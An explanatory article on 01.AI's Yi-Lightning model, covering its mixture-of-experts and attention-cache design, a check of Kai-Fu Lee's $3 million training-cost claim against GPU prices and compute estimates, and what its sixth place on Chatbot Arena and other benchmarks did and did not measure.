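# 01.AI's Yi-Large and Yi-Lightning models and the claim of training for $3 million

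## The two models and how Yi-Lightning was made cheap to train and run

01.AI is a Beijing company that builds large language models, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Kai-Fu Lee founded it in May 2023. According to 01.AI's *Company Overview*, he had earlier founded Microsoft Research Asia, headed Google's business in Greater China and started the venture capital firm Sinovation Ventures. The company's early models, most notably Yi-34B, released in November 2023, were open, meaning anyone could download and run them.

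In May 2024 01.AI released Yi-Large, a closed model that customers could use over the internet but not download. NVIDIA's *Yi-Large Model Card* records that the model is dense, meaning that it uses all of its parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) on every piece of text. Yi-Lightning, released on 16 October 2024, is also closed, but it is a mixture of experts (MoE), a design in which each piece of text passes through only a few of the model's many sub-networks.

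Language models read and write text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. In pre-training, the first and largest stage, a model learns to predict text from a very large corpus. Post-training then teaches it to follow instructions and give answers people prefer. Inference means running the finished model to answer requests. All three run on GPUs, processors that carry out many calculations at once. Rai (2024), in *China is still waiting for its ‘ChatGPT moment’*, reported that 01.AI used Nvidia's H100 and the slightly slower H800.

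TMTPost's *Top LLMs in China and the U.S. Only 5 Months Apart* (2024) reports that Lee said at Yi-Lightning's launch that pre-training had used 2,000 GPUs for a month and a half and cost a little over $3 million. The model had just entered the public leaderboard Chatbot Arena in sixth place. Readers disagree about what the $3 million covers, what sixth place measured, and what the episode shows about US limits on chip sales to China. All three disputes depend partly on how 01.AI built the model.

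### From a dense model to small experts

Lee later attributed the design to disappointment with Yi-Large. In Wallstreetcn's *In conversation with Kai-Fu Lee* (2025), an interview with the Chinese outlet LatePost, he recalled realizing when Yi-Large was released that it was "neither fast nor cheap". 01.AI dropped its plan for a still larger model, Yi-X-Large, between May and June 2024. It was already working on the mixture-of-experts model that became Yi-Lightning.

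In a dense model, the computation for each token grows with the size of the whole model. A mixture-of-experts (MoE) model can be large in total while doing little computation on each token. Each layer of an ordinary language model contains a feed-forward network, a block that processes tokens one at a time. An MoE layer has many such blocks, called experts, and a small router that scores them for each token and sends the token to the few with the highest scores. All the experts still have to be held in GPU memory, so the design saves computation but not memory.

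01.AI went further and split the experts into smaller ones. Its *Yi-Lightning Technical Report* (2024) observes that a token effectively uses only some of the parameters within an expert, so part of the arithmetic is wasted. With smaller experts and more of them used per token, the router can choose a combination that suits the token better. 01.AI has not published its own numbers, but as an illustration, if a layer has eight experts and each token uses two, there are 28 possible pairs. If every expert is split into four and each token uses eight of the resulting 32, the amount of arithmetic stays the same while the number of possible combinations rises to about 10.5 million. The idea came from DeepSeekMoE, a design that DeepSeek, another Chinese developer, had published earlier in 2024.

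01.AI found that splitting experts very finely reduced training throughput, the number of tokens the cluster can process per second, because using more experts per token means sending more copies of each token around the cluster. The company therefore split its experts only as far as training stayed efficient, and gave up any further gain in quality that finer splitting might have brought.

### Spreading the tokens

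A router without any constraint tends to favor a few experts. Those experts receive more training and score higher still, until the rest go unused. To prevent this, 01.AI began with a method from Switch Transformer, an earlier mixture-of-experts model. The method adds a penalty that training has to keep low along with the model's prediction errors.

penalty = α × N × (f₁P₁ + f₂P₂ + … + f_N P_N)

Here N is the number of experts, fᵢ is the fraction of tokens in a batch for which the router ranks expert i first, and Pᵢ is the average probability the router assigns to expert i. The constant α sets the weight of the penalty.

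The penalty falls as the tokens spread more evenly across the experts. With four experts and α left out, an even spread makes every f and every P 1/4. Each product is then 1/16, the four products add up to 1/4, and multiplying by N = 4 gives 1. If two experts share all the tokens equally, the result is 2. If the router sends every token to one expert with full confidence, f and P are both 1 for that expert and 0 for the others, and the result is 4.

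This prevented collapse, but 01.AI found it too restrictive no matter how carefully the company tuned α, probably because real text is uneven. A batch full of computer code should send more tokens to some experts than to others, and pushing every expert toward an equal share works against the specialization the design is meant to produce.

Efficient training requires only that no part of the cluster has far more to do than the rest. In a cluster of this kind, different GPUs hold different experts, an arrangement called expert parallelism. 01.AI relaxed the constraint from individual experts to expert-parallel groups, applying the same formula to the experts and tokens of one group at a time. At every MoE layer, though, the GPUs send tokens to wherever the chosen experts are and then collect the results, and if one GPU receives too many tokens at once, others still have to wait for it. Finer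 experts make this worse because there is more to send. 01.AI therefore divided the experts in each group into smaller partitions and added a third penalty to even out the tokens across them.

The final recipe keeps all three penalties but weights them very differently. α is 0.001 for partitions (the newest penalty), 0.0001 for groups and 0.000001 for individual experts (the original penalty). In the four-expert example, going from a perfect spread to total collapse would raise the original penalty only from 0.000001 to 0.000004. 01.AI published no comparison of training runs with and without the two added penalties, so it is unknown how much time they saved.

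### Storing less of the earlier text

Besides using experts to reduce computation, Yi-Lightning's design also reduces memory use, which matters most once the model is in service. When a model generates text, it uses attention to draw on earlier tokens for each new one. To avoid repeating calculations, the system stores two sets of numbers, called keys and values, for every earlier token in every layer. This KV cache grows with the length of the text, and the more GPU memory it takes up, the fewer users one GPU can serve at a time.

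01.AI observed that most of the model's attention goes to nearby text and that only a small part of the model handles distant connections. Three of every four attention layers in Yi-Lightning therefore attend only to a sliding window of recent tokens, so their cache stops growing once the window is full. The fourth layer attends to the full context. Consecutive full-attention layers also share one cache, which halves the cache memory they need. 01.AI says these changes together reduce cache memory by up to 82.8%.

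That figure can be rebuilt. Assume that every layer would otherwise need the same amount of memory. The full-attention layers are a quarter of the total and sharing halves them, which leaves 1/8. The other three-quarters shrink to the ratio of the window to the length of the text:

remaining memory = 1/8 + 3/4 × (window ÷ text length)

Yi-Lightning handles up to 64K (65,536) tokens. A window of 4,096 tokens is 1/16 of that, which would leave 17.2% of the memory in use and save 82.8%, exactly as reported. A window half that size would save 85.2%, and one twice that size would save 78.1%. The *Yi-Lightning Technical Report* does not state a window size, so 4,096 is an inference, but the match makes another value unlikely.

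The formula also shows that the saving reaches its "up to" figure only when the text fills the whole 64K. The saving falls to 50% at 8,192 tokens. For a conversation that fits inside the attention window, only the sharing between layers helps, and it saves 12.5%.

### Training schedule and engineering

01.AI pre-trained the model in three stages. The first stage emphasizes varied data. The second gradually shifts toward high-quality material, with more weight on complex reasoning and on languages with little available text. In the third, which uses about 12.5% of the training tokens, the learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the parameters) drops quickly while the share of high-quality text rises again. 01.AI designed the third stage so that it could be run several times for different uses without repeating the first two.

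For most of its training, Yi-Lightning processed text in pieces of 8,192 tokens. 01.AI then extended this length to 64K by training on a further 20 billion tokens. That is a small addition. The earlier open Yi models, according to systems-analysis.ru's *Yi (01.AI)*, trained on 3.1 trillion tokens, more than 150 times as many. By 01.AI's measurement, changing how the cluster divides long texts among GPUs sped up this kind of training by as much as 70%.

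The remaining engineering figures also come from the company. 01.AI reports that its cluster spent more than 99% of its running time on useful training, and it puts the figure for Meta, Google and Alibaba at more than 90%. Large clusters break down often, and after each failure the run restarts from the last saved copy of the model. 01.AI cut the time for saving a copy from several minutes to between 3 and 5 seconds by writing to memory first, so it could save more often and lose less work. Over a month and a half, the difference between 90% and 99% is a modest gain of about four days. The 99% figure also does not measure how hard the GPUs were working, since a cluster can run without interruption and still reach well under half of its theoretical peak speed.

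01.AI claims 95% GPU utilization when serving the model under heavy load, compared with less than 70% for conventional systems. The claim comes from a discussion of idle time between steps, so the figure most likely measures the share of time a GPU is busy, not how close it runs to its peak speed. The company also designed the model around FP8, a format that stores each number in eight bits instead of the usual sixteen, and wrote its own FP8 code for the expert layers. That code reaches 1,200 trillion operations per second on one Hopper GPU (the Nvidia generation that includes the H100 and H800), more than double the earlier speed for those layers.

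It is less clear whether 01.AI also pre-trained Yi-Lightning in FP8, since it presents these results under inference. But according to NVIDIA, 01.AI had built an FP8 training system for Yi-Large that ran 1.3 times as fast as training in the sixteen-bit format BF16. Because low precision can harm a training run without obvious signs, the engineers periodically trained in both formats, compared the results, and used BF16 to correct the run where the results diverged.

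The result users could see was speed. According to Pandaily's *01.AI Releases New Flagship Model Yi-Lightning*, the company said at launch that the model took half as long as Yi-Large to begin an answer and had a top generation speed nearly 40% higher. TMTPost also reported "nearly 40%". Three months later Lee told LatePost that Yi-Lightning was several times faster than Yi-Large. He didn't specify a measure, and he may have meant a different one, such as the total output of a GPU serving many people at once. The launch figure is safer to use because it specifies what was measured.

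### Size, omissions and safety

None of these gains is large enough to explain a very cheap model. The 95% utilization gives a gain of about 1.4 times over a system at 70%, and the steadier cluster gives about 1.1 times. A mixture-of-experts model normally saves the most by using only part of its parameters for each token, but 01.AI has not disclosed what share Yi-Lightning uses. The *Yi-Lightning Technical Report* omits the number of experts, the active parameters per token, the total training tokens, the GPU-hours and the cost.

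The *Company Overview* on 01.AI's website lists both Yi-Large and Yi-Lightning as models of 100 billion parameters, but the figure is probably imprecise. Wenxuecity's (2024) Chinese coverage of Yi-Large used the word *qianyi*, literally "a hundred billion", which often describes any model in the hundreds of billions. NVIDIA's page also briefly mentions a trillion-parameter model in its account of 01.AI's FP8 training, perhaps a leftover reference to the abandoned Yi-X-Large.

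Even an exact count of a model's total parameters would not be enough to work out its cost, which also depends on how many it uses on each token. A model of 100 billion parameters that uses 10 billion on each token does roughly a quarter of the arithmetic of one of the same size that uses 40 billion, and the two look alike from outside.

01.AI also discloses little about safety. It describes a framework named RAISE (Responsible AI Safety Engine) with four parts: filters on the pre-training data, rewards for safe answers and penalties for harmful ones in post-training, a screen on user input, and a check on the model's output for legal compliance, bias and accuracy. The company published no measured results for any of them, including the rate of harmful answers or tests against users who try to get around the filters. The document that describes RAISE does report the model's scores on eight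 benchmarks of knowledge, mathematics, coding and conversation.

### Price

01.AI charged 0.99 yuan, about 14 US cents, per million tokens. Lee told TMTPost that the company was not selling at a loss and had added a small margin to its costs. TechRadar's *OpenAI spent $80M to $100M training GPT-4* quotes him as saying "our inference cost is 10 cents per million tokens," which is consistent with that claim and leaves 4 cents for profit and everything else. The cost per token depends heavily on demand, because the GPUs cost the same whether they are busy or idle. At half the traffic, it would be close to 20 cents, more than 01.AI charged.

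A comparison with OpenAI's models circulated in the weeks after the launch. In the version that Fanatical Futurist (2024) printed, "inference" costs 14 cents per million tokens for Yi-Lightning, 26 cents for OpenAI's small model o1-mini and $4.40 for its much larger GPT-4o. The 14 cents is 01.AI's selling price, not its cost, and the OpenAI figures look like selling prices too. The 26 cents also seems to be the price of a different model, GPT-4o mini. OpenAI's list price for o1-mini that autumn was $3 per million tokens of input and $12 per million of output. GPT-4o mini cost 15 cents and 60 cents, which averages 26 cents if three-quarters of the tokens are input. The same weighting of GPT-4o's prices, $2.50 and $10, gives $4.38. If so, Yi-Lightning sold for about half the price of GPT-4o mini and a thirtieth of the price of GPT-4o. Lee also gave LatePost a ratio of one-thirtieth.

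The steepest price drop was between 01.AI's own models. Lee had told Rai in May that Yi-Large would cost $2.50 per million input tokens and $12 per million output tokens. Five months later, Yi-Lightning was about 18 times cheaper for input and 86 times cheaper for output. That is far faster than the tenfold annual fall Lee expected across the industry in his May remarks, published by Wenxuecity. In the same remarks, he refused to follow Chinese rivals into a price war and likened Yi-Large to a Tesla, which need not get cheaper just because other cars do. Some of the later drop may therefore have come from giving up Yi-Large's profit margin. 01.AI gave no serving cost for Yi-Large, so the share due to engineering is unknown.

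## Whether Yi-Lightning was trained for $3 million

Lee gave the $3 million figure at least twice, in different words. In his launch statement to TMTPost in October 2024, it covered only pre-training, on 2,000 GPUs for a month and a half. He said this was 1–2% of the cost of Grok, the model from Elon Musk's company xAI. He also said that each "production run for pre-training" costs 01.AI $3 million to $4 million. A production run is the final training run that produces the released model, so the term excludes earlier experiments and failed attempts.

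Lee mentioned production runs when the interviewer asked about reports that some of China's leading AI startups had given up pre-training. He replied that they had enough money to continue. It makes sense for a company deciding whether to train another model to quote the price of one more run.

In November he gave a shorter version that mentioned neither pre-training nor production runs. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese company trained GPT-4 rival with just 2,000 GPUs* quotes him as saying that his friends in Silicon Valley were shocked that "we trained the model with only $3 million", when OpenAI's GPT-4 had cost $80 million to $100 million. In a longer quotation in TechRadar, he added that with excellent engineering nobody has to spend a billion dollars to train a great model.

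There is a good case for Lee's figure. 01.AI trained Yi-Lightning about two years after OpenAI trained GPT-4. It had faster chips, a design that does less computation per token, and published research that other companies had paid for, so one would expect training to cost much less. One can also check his figure against market prices.

### The price of 2,000 GPUs for six weeks

Running 2,000 GPUs for 45 days takes 2.16 million GPU-hours. At $3 million, each GPU-hour costs $1.39, and at $4 million it costs $1.85. These figures should be compared with rental prices because 01.AI trains its models on cloud services. In KrASIA's *Kai-Fu Lee sets the record straight on 01.AI’s pivot*, a January 2025 interview, Lee said, "We don't own GPUs".

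*Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) assumes that an Nvidia H800 rents for $1.50 to $3.00 an hour. Denain and Wu wrote the study for Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the computation and money behind AI models. At those prices, Yi-Lightning's run would cost between $3.2 million and $6.5 million. Lee's "over $3 million" is at the bottom of that range, so if his other figures are right, 01.AI must have paid close to $1.50 an hour. It may well have got that rate, since one of its main investors was Alibaba, which runs a large cloud business, but neither company has published a rate.

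The run may also have been shorter. *Compute-intensive models*, an Epoch database, cites a post in which Lee said training took one month on 2,000 H100s, so this duration and the longer one can't both be exact. One month would be about 1.46 million GPU-hours, which $3 million would cover at $2.05 an hour, an ordinary price.

Tom's Hardware raised a different objection. It put the price of an H100 at around $30,000 and calculated that 2,000 of them would cost $6 million, twice what Lee said he had spent. The correct total is $60 million, but a buyer gets years of use from a chip, and this run lasted six weeks. Spread evenly over four years, $60 million comes to about $1.8 million for 45 days. Adding servers, networking, electricity and the cloud provider's profit would bring the total close to Lee's figure.

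Lee's numbers are consistent with one another and roughly match market prices, but these checks can't show that they are true, because the GPU count, the duration and the cost all come from him.

### How much computation the money bought

A dollar figure depends on what a company pays for its chips, so computation is a better basis for comparing models. The usual unit is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. Denain and Wu's method for converting computation into cost also works in reverse:

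total FLOP = GPU-hours × 3,600 × peak FLOP per second × utilization

Utilization is the share of a GPU's theoretical peak speed that a training run achieves. Denain and Wu use a peak of 989 trillion FLOP per second and a utilization of 15% to 35%. With 2.16 million GPU-hours, that puts Yi-Lightning's training compute at 1.2 × 10²⁴ to 2.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 took 21 trillion trillion operations to train, or 8 to 18 times as many as Yi-Lightning. That estimate is rough, with a 90% confidence interval of 8.2 to 44 trillion trillion. The estimate for Yi-Lightning would be higher if 01.AI pre-trained the model in FP8, because the chips' peak speed is about 1.5 times higher in that format. At the same utilization, GPT-4 would then have taken 5 to 12 times as many operations.

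Lee's dollar figures imply a wider gap, of 27 to 33 times, mostly because the two companies used different chips. OpenAI trained GPT-4 on Nvidia's A100, an older GPU with less than a third of the H100's peak speed. At 30% utilization, GPT-4 would have needed about 62 million A100-hours, 29 times as many GPU-hours as Yi-Lightning. At a total cost of $80 million to $100 million, each hour would have cost $1.28 to $1.60. That is close to the $1.39 implied for Yi-Lightning, but 01.AI got far more computation out of each hour.

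This calculation also supports Lee's comparison with GPT-4. OpenAI has not released its training costs (Sternlicht, 2025, *China’s MiniMax debuts M1 AI model that it says costs 200x less*), so the $80 million to $100 million is an estimate, but it is about what the GPU time for GPT-4's final run alone would cost. Lee was therefore probably comparing one final run with another, and his comparison leaves out the research behind GPT-4 too.

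GPT-4's age weakens the comparison. OpenAI released it in March 2023, 19 months before Yi-Lightning, and training methods improved a great deal in between. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in June 2024, is closer in time. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said it cost "a few $10M's to train", according to the *Compute-intensive models* database. That is closer to ten times Yi-Lightning's claimed $3 million than to thirty times.

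Lee's comparison with Grok is harder to support. If $3 million is 1–2% of Grok's cost, Grok cost $150 million to $300 million. Epoch AI estimates that Grok-2, the xAI model that shared sixth place with Yi-Lightning, took 30 trillion trillion FLOP to train. Yi-Lightning's training compute is 4–9% of that. Lee may have had xAI's next model in mind. He told TMTPost that others were training on 100,000 GPUs while 01.AI used 2,000, or 2% as many. The Epoch database lists 100,000 H100s for Grok-3, released the following February.

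### Epoch's two descriptions of Yi-Lightning

Epoch AI has published two descriptions of Yi-Lightning's training compute that seem to conflict. Its page on models trained with more than 10 trillion trillion FLOP, a threshold used in the European Union's AI Act, names Yi-Lightning and Meta's Llama-3 70B as examples of models "known to be trained with just under" that amount. To find candidates for the page, Epoch looked for models that scored higher than these. But its database entry for Yi-Lightning gives 1.5 trillion trillion FLOP, less than a sixth of the threshold.

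The database entry is more reliable because it includes its calculation, which multiplies the peak speed of 2,000 H100s by one month and assumes 30% utilization. Using a month and a half instead gives 2.3 trillion trillion FLOP. "Just under" 10 trillion trillion FLOP describes Llama-3 70B well, at 7.9 trillion trillion, but not Yi-Lightning. In the usual sixteen-bit format, 2,000 H100s could not reach 10 trillion trillion FLOP in 45 days even at their full theoretical speed.

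The entry is labeled "Confident", but it rests on Lee's own statement. DeepSeek-V2.5, a mixture-of-experts model released a month before Yi-Lightning, provides better independent support. DeepSeek published how many parameters its models use on each token and how many tokens it trained them on, so outsiders can calculate the computation without a statement about cost. The database lists 1.8 trillion trillion FLOP for DeepSeek-V2.5, which is within the range for Yi-Lightning. In 01.AI's own tests, Yi-Lightning beat DeepSeek-V2.5 on six of eight benchmarks, mostly by small margins. DeepSeek had therefore built a model of roughly similar quality with roughly the same amount of computation.

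Yi-Lightning's good results are not evidence of a hidden, larger budget either, because estimates of computation based on benchmark scores can be several times too high for an efficient model. Epoch AI sometimes makes such estimates when a developer discloses too little. When it tested the method on models whose computation it already knew, the estimate for DeepSeek-V2 was 4.6 trillion trillion FLOP, but the true figure was 1.0 trillion trillion.

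### What the $3 million leaves out

DeepSeek was more careful to say what its own cost figure covers. Its *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report*, published in December 2024, puts the cost of training DeepSeek-V3 at $5.576 million, based on 2.788 million H800-hours at an assumed $2 an hour. The company says this covers only the official training run and excludes earlier research and experiments on architectures, algorithms and data. At $2 an hour, Yi-Lightning's 2.16 million GPU-hours would cost $4.3 million, so more than half of the difference between the two models' reported costs comes from the hourly price.

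DeepSeek's total includes post-training, while Lee's October figure covers only pre-training. This probably makes little difference in GPU time, since extending DeepSeek-V3 to longer texts and post-training it took less than 5% of its GPU-hours. The larger omissions are the cost of the work before the final run and the pay of the people who did it.

The *Yi-Lightning Technical Report* describes some of this work. 01.AI settled the mix of pre-training data through "extensive experimentation", which normally means training many smaller models on different mixes and comparing them. It used earlier Yi models to label text, then trained classifiers on those labels to sort the corpus. For post-training, it built a reward model, which scores answers. To choose the reward model's training data, it trained a trial version on each candidate dataset and kept only the datasets that gave good results.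 It also paid for human judgments of answers, or had its own staff make them. 01.AI has not published the cost of any of these steps.

The $3 million figure also leaves out salaries. The report credits about 40 people, a dozen of them for infrastructure. If each earned a hypothetical and modest $75,000 a year, a year of their pay would equal the cost of the final run. Some of the savings on GPUs came from these engineers' work, so a full account would include their pay.

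01.AI had also trained other models before Yi-Lightning, which builds on the data processing the company developed for its open models. Epoch estimates in its database that training Yi-Large took 1.8 trillion trillion FLOP, about as much as Yi-Lightning, but the estimate is speculative because it assumes the same amount of training text as for older Yi models. If it is roughly right, training Yi-Large alone could have cost a few million dollars. 01.AI has not said whether it spent anything on training Yi-X-Large before dropping it.

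### Final runs as a share of research spending

The best evidence on how much companies spend outside final runs comes from Denain and Wu's study. Two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026 and had to disclose what they spent on computing for research and development. Denain and Wu estimated the computation behind the models each company released, converted it to dollars and compared it with the disclosed spending. They matched each period of spending with models released about three months later, since companies pay for a model before it comes out. OpenAI had made no such disclosure, so they used an earlier Epoch estimate for 2024.

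Final training runs made up 9.6% of research computing costs at OpenAI, 22.6% at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai. The rest went to experiments, artificial training data, unreleased models and other research. The MiniMax figure is the least certain because about 40% of its estimated final-run cost comes from one video model, Hailuo 02, which may have cost between $5 million and $51 million. Excluding the final runs of MiniMax's video models lowers its share to 12.2%, which is a lower bound because the total still includes research spending on those models.

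Applying these shares to Yi-Lightning would raise the $3 million to $13 million at MiniMax's ratio, $24 million at Z.ai's and $31 million at OpenAI's. These figures are only illustrative, because the shares cover a company's spending on all its models over a year, and 01.AI has never published its own. The shares also leave out salaries. Still, even the lowest figure is close to 01.AI's 2024 revenue, which KrASIA reports as more than 100 million yuan, or about $14 million.

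01.AI may have needed fewer experiments than a leading company. A follower can read the leaders' papers and avoid paying for ideas that don't work, so a larger share of its spending should go to final runs. Denain and Wu found the evidence for this explanation inconclusive. They had only three companies to compare, and MiniMax's share fits the explanation but Z.ai's doesn't.

Including research costs would not necessarily narrow the cost gap with GPT-4, since OpenAI did research too. If final runs took the same share of spending at both companies, GPT-4 would still have cost about 30 times as much. The omission matters more if $3 million is taken as the price of building such a model from scratch. A new company with $3 million could pay for the last six weeks of the work, but it would have no tested data, training software or engineers.

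A company's figure for training one model can be far lower than its total spending on computing for research and development. In June 2025, Sternlicht reported that MiniMax said its M1 model had cost 200 times less to train than GPT-4, which would be about half a million dollars. According to Denain and Wu, MiniMax spent $141 million on computing for research and development in the year to September 2025.

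Some developers have been reluctant to give a figure. In November 2025, press reports put the cost of training Kimi K2 Thinking, a model from the Beijing startup Moonshot AI, at $4.6 million. Moonshot's chief executive, Yang Zhilin, replied that this was not an official number and that the cost was hard to quantify because "a major part is research and experiments" (Lv, 2025, *Moonshot AI’s CEO Says Reported USD4.6 Million Cost of Training Kimi K2*).

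### Answers written by other models

01.AI also benefited from work that may never have appeared in its accounts. In the first part of post-training, it trained Yi-Lightning on 1.3 million examples, mostly in mathematics and coding, and then on 300,000 more general examples. According to the *Yi-Lightning Technical Report*, 01.AI used "multiple advanced models" to write answers for general tasks and checked them with software and people. The report does not name the models.

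They may have included 01.AI's own Yi-Large. If some came from other companies, those companies had paid to develop abilities that Yi-Lightning partly learned by imitation. This practice, known as distillation, is common. In the KrASIA interview, Lee described large models as "teacher models" that pass on their abilities to smaller ones, and called this a key training strategy. Denain and Wu list distillation among the ways a follower can avoid expensive experiments. They also cite a disclosure by Anthropic that MiniMax had extracted more than 13 million exchanges from its Claude models, but they make no such allegation about 01.AI.

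Buying answers from another company's model costs very little. If GPT-4o had written all 300,000 general examples at 1,000 tokens each, the whole set would have cost $3,000 at $10 per million output tokens. Even a complete list of 01.AI's expenses would therefore be almost no help in judging how much Yi-Lightning benefited from models that other companies had spent tens of millions of dollars to train.

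## What sixth place on Chatbot Arena measured

A low training cost matters only if the model is good, and the main evidence for Yi-Lightning's quality was its sixth place on Chatbot Arena. LMSYS, a group of researchers at UC Berkeley and other universities, started this public website in 2023. A visitor types a request, two anonymous models answer, and the visitor votes for the better answer or declares a tie. According to LMSYS's announcement of the site, *Chatbot Arena* (2023), the rankings use only votes that people cast before they see the models' names.

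### From votes to a rank

The Arena turns votes into scores with the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method that also serves to rate players in games. It looks for the set of scores that best fits all the recorded votes, so a win over a strong model counts for more than a win over a weak one. Leaving ties aside, the scores of two models A and B give the share of votes A should win against B:

A's expected share = 1 / (1 + 10^((B's score − A's score) / 400))

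Equal scores give 50%, and a lead of 100 points gives 64%.

On 16 October 2024 Yi-Lightning entered the leaderboard with 1287 points. It shared sixth place with xAI's Grok-2, which had taken far more computation to train. The May 2024 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o was seventh with 1285. With a two-point lead, Yi-Lightning's expected record against GPT-4o was about 503 wins and 497 losses in a thousand votes between the two models.

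A lead this small is well within the margin of error. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) calculate in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that a score based on 3,000 votes has a standard error of about 6 points, and that the error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of votes. By their formula, establishing a two-point difference with 95% confidence would take about 230,000 votes on each model. Yi-Lightning had about 29,000 votes by the following June.

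The Arena's ranks account for this uncertainty. A model's rank is one plus the number of models that are clearly better, meaning their whole margin of error lies above its own. Sixth place therefore means five models were clearly better than Yi-Lightning.

This rule can favor a new model, because having few votes gives it a wide margin of error, and fewer rivals then score far enough above it to outrank it. Cherry AI's *Model Leaderboard*, a copy of the Arena's rankings for 22 June 2025, lists a Google model in 40th place with 1303 points and an Anthropic model in 41st with 1307. The Google model's margin was nine points either way, and the Anthropic model's was three or four. The same effect may have put Yi-Lightning ahead of GPT-4o, which had been receiving votes since May.

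### Five months behind OpenAI

Yi-Lightning ranked higher in several categories than it did overall. It came second in Chinese, third in mathematics and multi-turn conversations, and fourth in coding, hard prompts and longer queries.

Wenxuecity reported that on 20 May 2024 01.AI's previous model, Yi-Large, ranked seventh of 44 models overall, joint first with GPT-4o in Chinese and second in coding. GPT-4o led the overall ranking with 1287 points and Yi-Large had about 1240, according to NewBeeNLP's *How LMSYS Chatbot Arena Ranks Yi‑Large Among Global LLMs*. With that gap, which Yi-Lightning later closed, Yi-Large would have won about 43% of its votes against GPT-4o.

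Lee told TMTPost that Yi-Lightning had surpassed the May version of GPT-4o, and that 01.AI was therefore "only 5 months behind" OpenAI. "Matched" would have been more accurate than "surpassed". 01.AI took about five months to catch up with that particular model, but OpenAI had released newer ones since, including o1 in September. Lee also described Yi-Lightning as the top Chinese model. He had been more cautious about Yi-Large in May, telling reporters he couldn't be sure it was the best in China because only three Chinese companies had models in the ranking.

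### The case for blind votes

In a 2024 interview, translated in Geopolitechs' *Kai-Fu Lee's latest remarks on LLM and China's AI industry*, Lee called the Arena "currently the fairest method" of comparing models. Huang Wenhao, who led model training at 01.AI, gave reasons for this view in Wenxuecity's report. The questions in a standard test are fixed, so a developer can generate training data that resembles them. Arena questions come from real users and keep changing, and Huang argued that nobody can predict them well enough to train for them. He also considered people's votes closer to what users want than grades from GPT-4, which has its own biases. The Arena's organizers have found that visitors' votes agree well with those of expert raters.

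Arena questions were more predictable than Huang thought. Singh and colleagues, most of whom work at Cohere, examined the prompts that the Arena had sent to Cohere's models. Of the prompts from December 2024, 7.3% came up again word for word in January.

They also trained three copies of a small model on the same amount of data, varying only the share that came from the Arena. On a set of hard Arena questions, the copy with no Arena data won 23.5% of comparisons with Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, and the copy with 70% won 49.9%. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, the score fell from 66.5% to 65.9%. Another language model judged the comparisons, so the results are only indirect evidence of how people would have voted. But they suggest that a developer can do much better on Arena questions without making its model more knowledgeable.

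The Arena also limits prompts to 12,000 characters, or roughly 3,000 tokens of English, so it could not test Yi-Lightning on anything near the 64K tokens the model can handle. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) argues that such leaderboards measure how persuasive typical users find a model's answers, not how well it performs in long tasks with real consequences.

### Results on other tests

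01.AI published Yi-Lightning's scores on eight other tests. A program can check the answers to the first four in the table: graduate-level science questions (GPQA), competition mathematics (MATH), short programming tasks (HumanEval) and instructions such as a required length or format (IFEval). GPT-4o graded the answers to the other four. The last column gives the best score among five open models.

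| Test | Yi-Large-Preview | Yi-Lightning | GPT-4o (May 2024) | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Best open-weight model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA | 43.8 | 50.9 | 51.9 | 57.8 | 53.0 |
| MATH | 62.6 | 76.4 | 76.0 | 74.0 | 82.7 |
| HumanEval | 75.6 | 83.5 | 90.5 | 88.3 | 86.0 |
| IFEval | 79.3 | 81.9 | 87.6 | 88.5 | 88.5 |
| WildBench | 55.3 | 65.1 | 59.3 | 54.7 | 59.9 |
| Arena-Hard | 79.1 | 91.8 | 92.9 | 85.6 | 90.5 |
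| AlignBench | 7.20 | 7.54 | 7.59 | 7.17 | 7.51 |
| MT-Bench | 8.32 | 8.75 | 8.59 | 6.96 | 8.62 |

Yi-Lightning's results on tests with checkable answers are mixed. It was slightly ahead of GPT-4o in mathematics but well behind Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B, which scored 82.7. On IFEval it scored lower than all five open-weight models, although DeepSeek-V2.5 was only 0.2 points ahead. Its HumanEval score is hard to reconcile with its fourth place in the Arena's coding category. HumanEval has only 164 problems, so Yi-Lightning trailed the best open-weight models by about four problems, but it trailed GPT-4o by about eleven.

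Yi-Lightning came first or second on every graded test. Only GPT-4o beat it, on Arena-Hard and AlignBench, and GPT-4o was grading its own answers. Some of the grades are odd. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 6.96 on MT-Bench, far below Llama 3.1 70B's 8.23, and the 70B model outscored the much larger Llama 3.1 405B on Arena-Hard.

01.AI attributes the contrast to its priorities. It relied more on its own staff's judgments of answers than on benchmark scores, and it did not insist on a fixed format for final answers when it trained the model in mathematics. The model may have lost some points as a result, because a program that expects a certain format can mark a correct answer wrong. This explanation is a weaker defense of the IFEval result, since businesses that build a model into their software often need it to follow a format exactly. 01.AI also notes that it tested the model on its own machines,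 and that the version it sells may score slightly lower because it gives up some accuracy for speed.

Yi-Lightning scored 13.8 points higher than Yi-Large-Preview on MATH, 7.9 higher on HumanEval and 7.1 higher on GPQA. A pleasant style doesn't raise scores on these benchmarks, so the gains are the best evidence that Yi-Lightning had become more capable and not just more likable.

### Training for preference

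01.AI also trained Yi-Lightning to give answers people prefer. It had Yi-Lightning write several answers to each prompt and scored them with the reward model it had trained on human ratings. It then paired the highest-scoring answer with the lowest-scoring one and kept only the pairs whose scores differed enough.

Those pairs went into direct preference optimization (DPO), which makes the better answer in each pair more likely and the worse one less likely. For each pair, DPO calculates a margin:

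margin = β × [log(p_better ÷ r_better) − log(p_worse ÷ r_worse)]

Here p is the probability that the model in training gives to an answer, r is the probability that a frozen earlier copy gives to it, and β is a constant that controls how far the model may move away from that copy. Training pushes 1 / (1 + e^(−margin)) toward 1. 01.AI calculated the frozen copy's probabilities in advance, so it didn't have to keep a second model in GPU memory.

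After a first stage on a fixed set of answer pairs, 01.AI ran two more rounds with new pairs. In each round, the latest version of the model generated 16 answers per prompt, from which the reward model again selected the pair.

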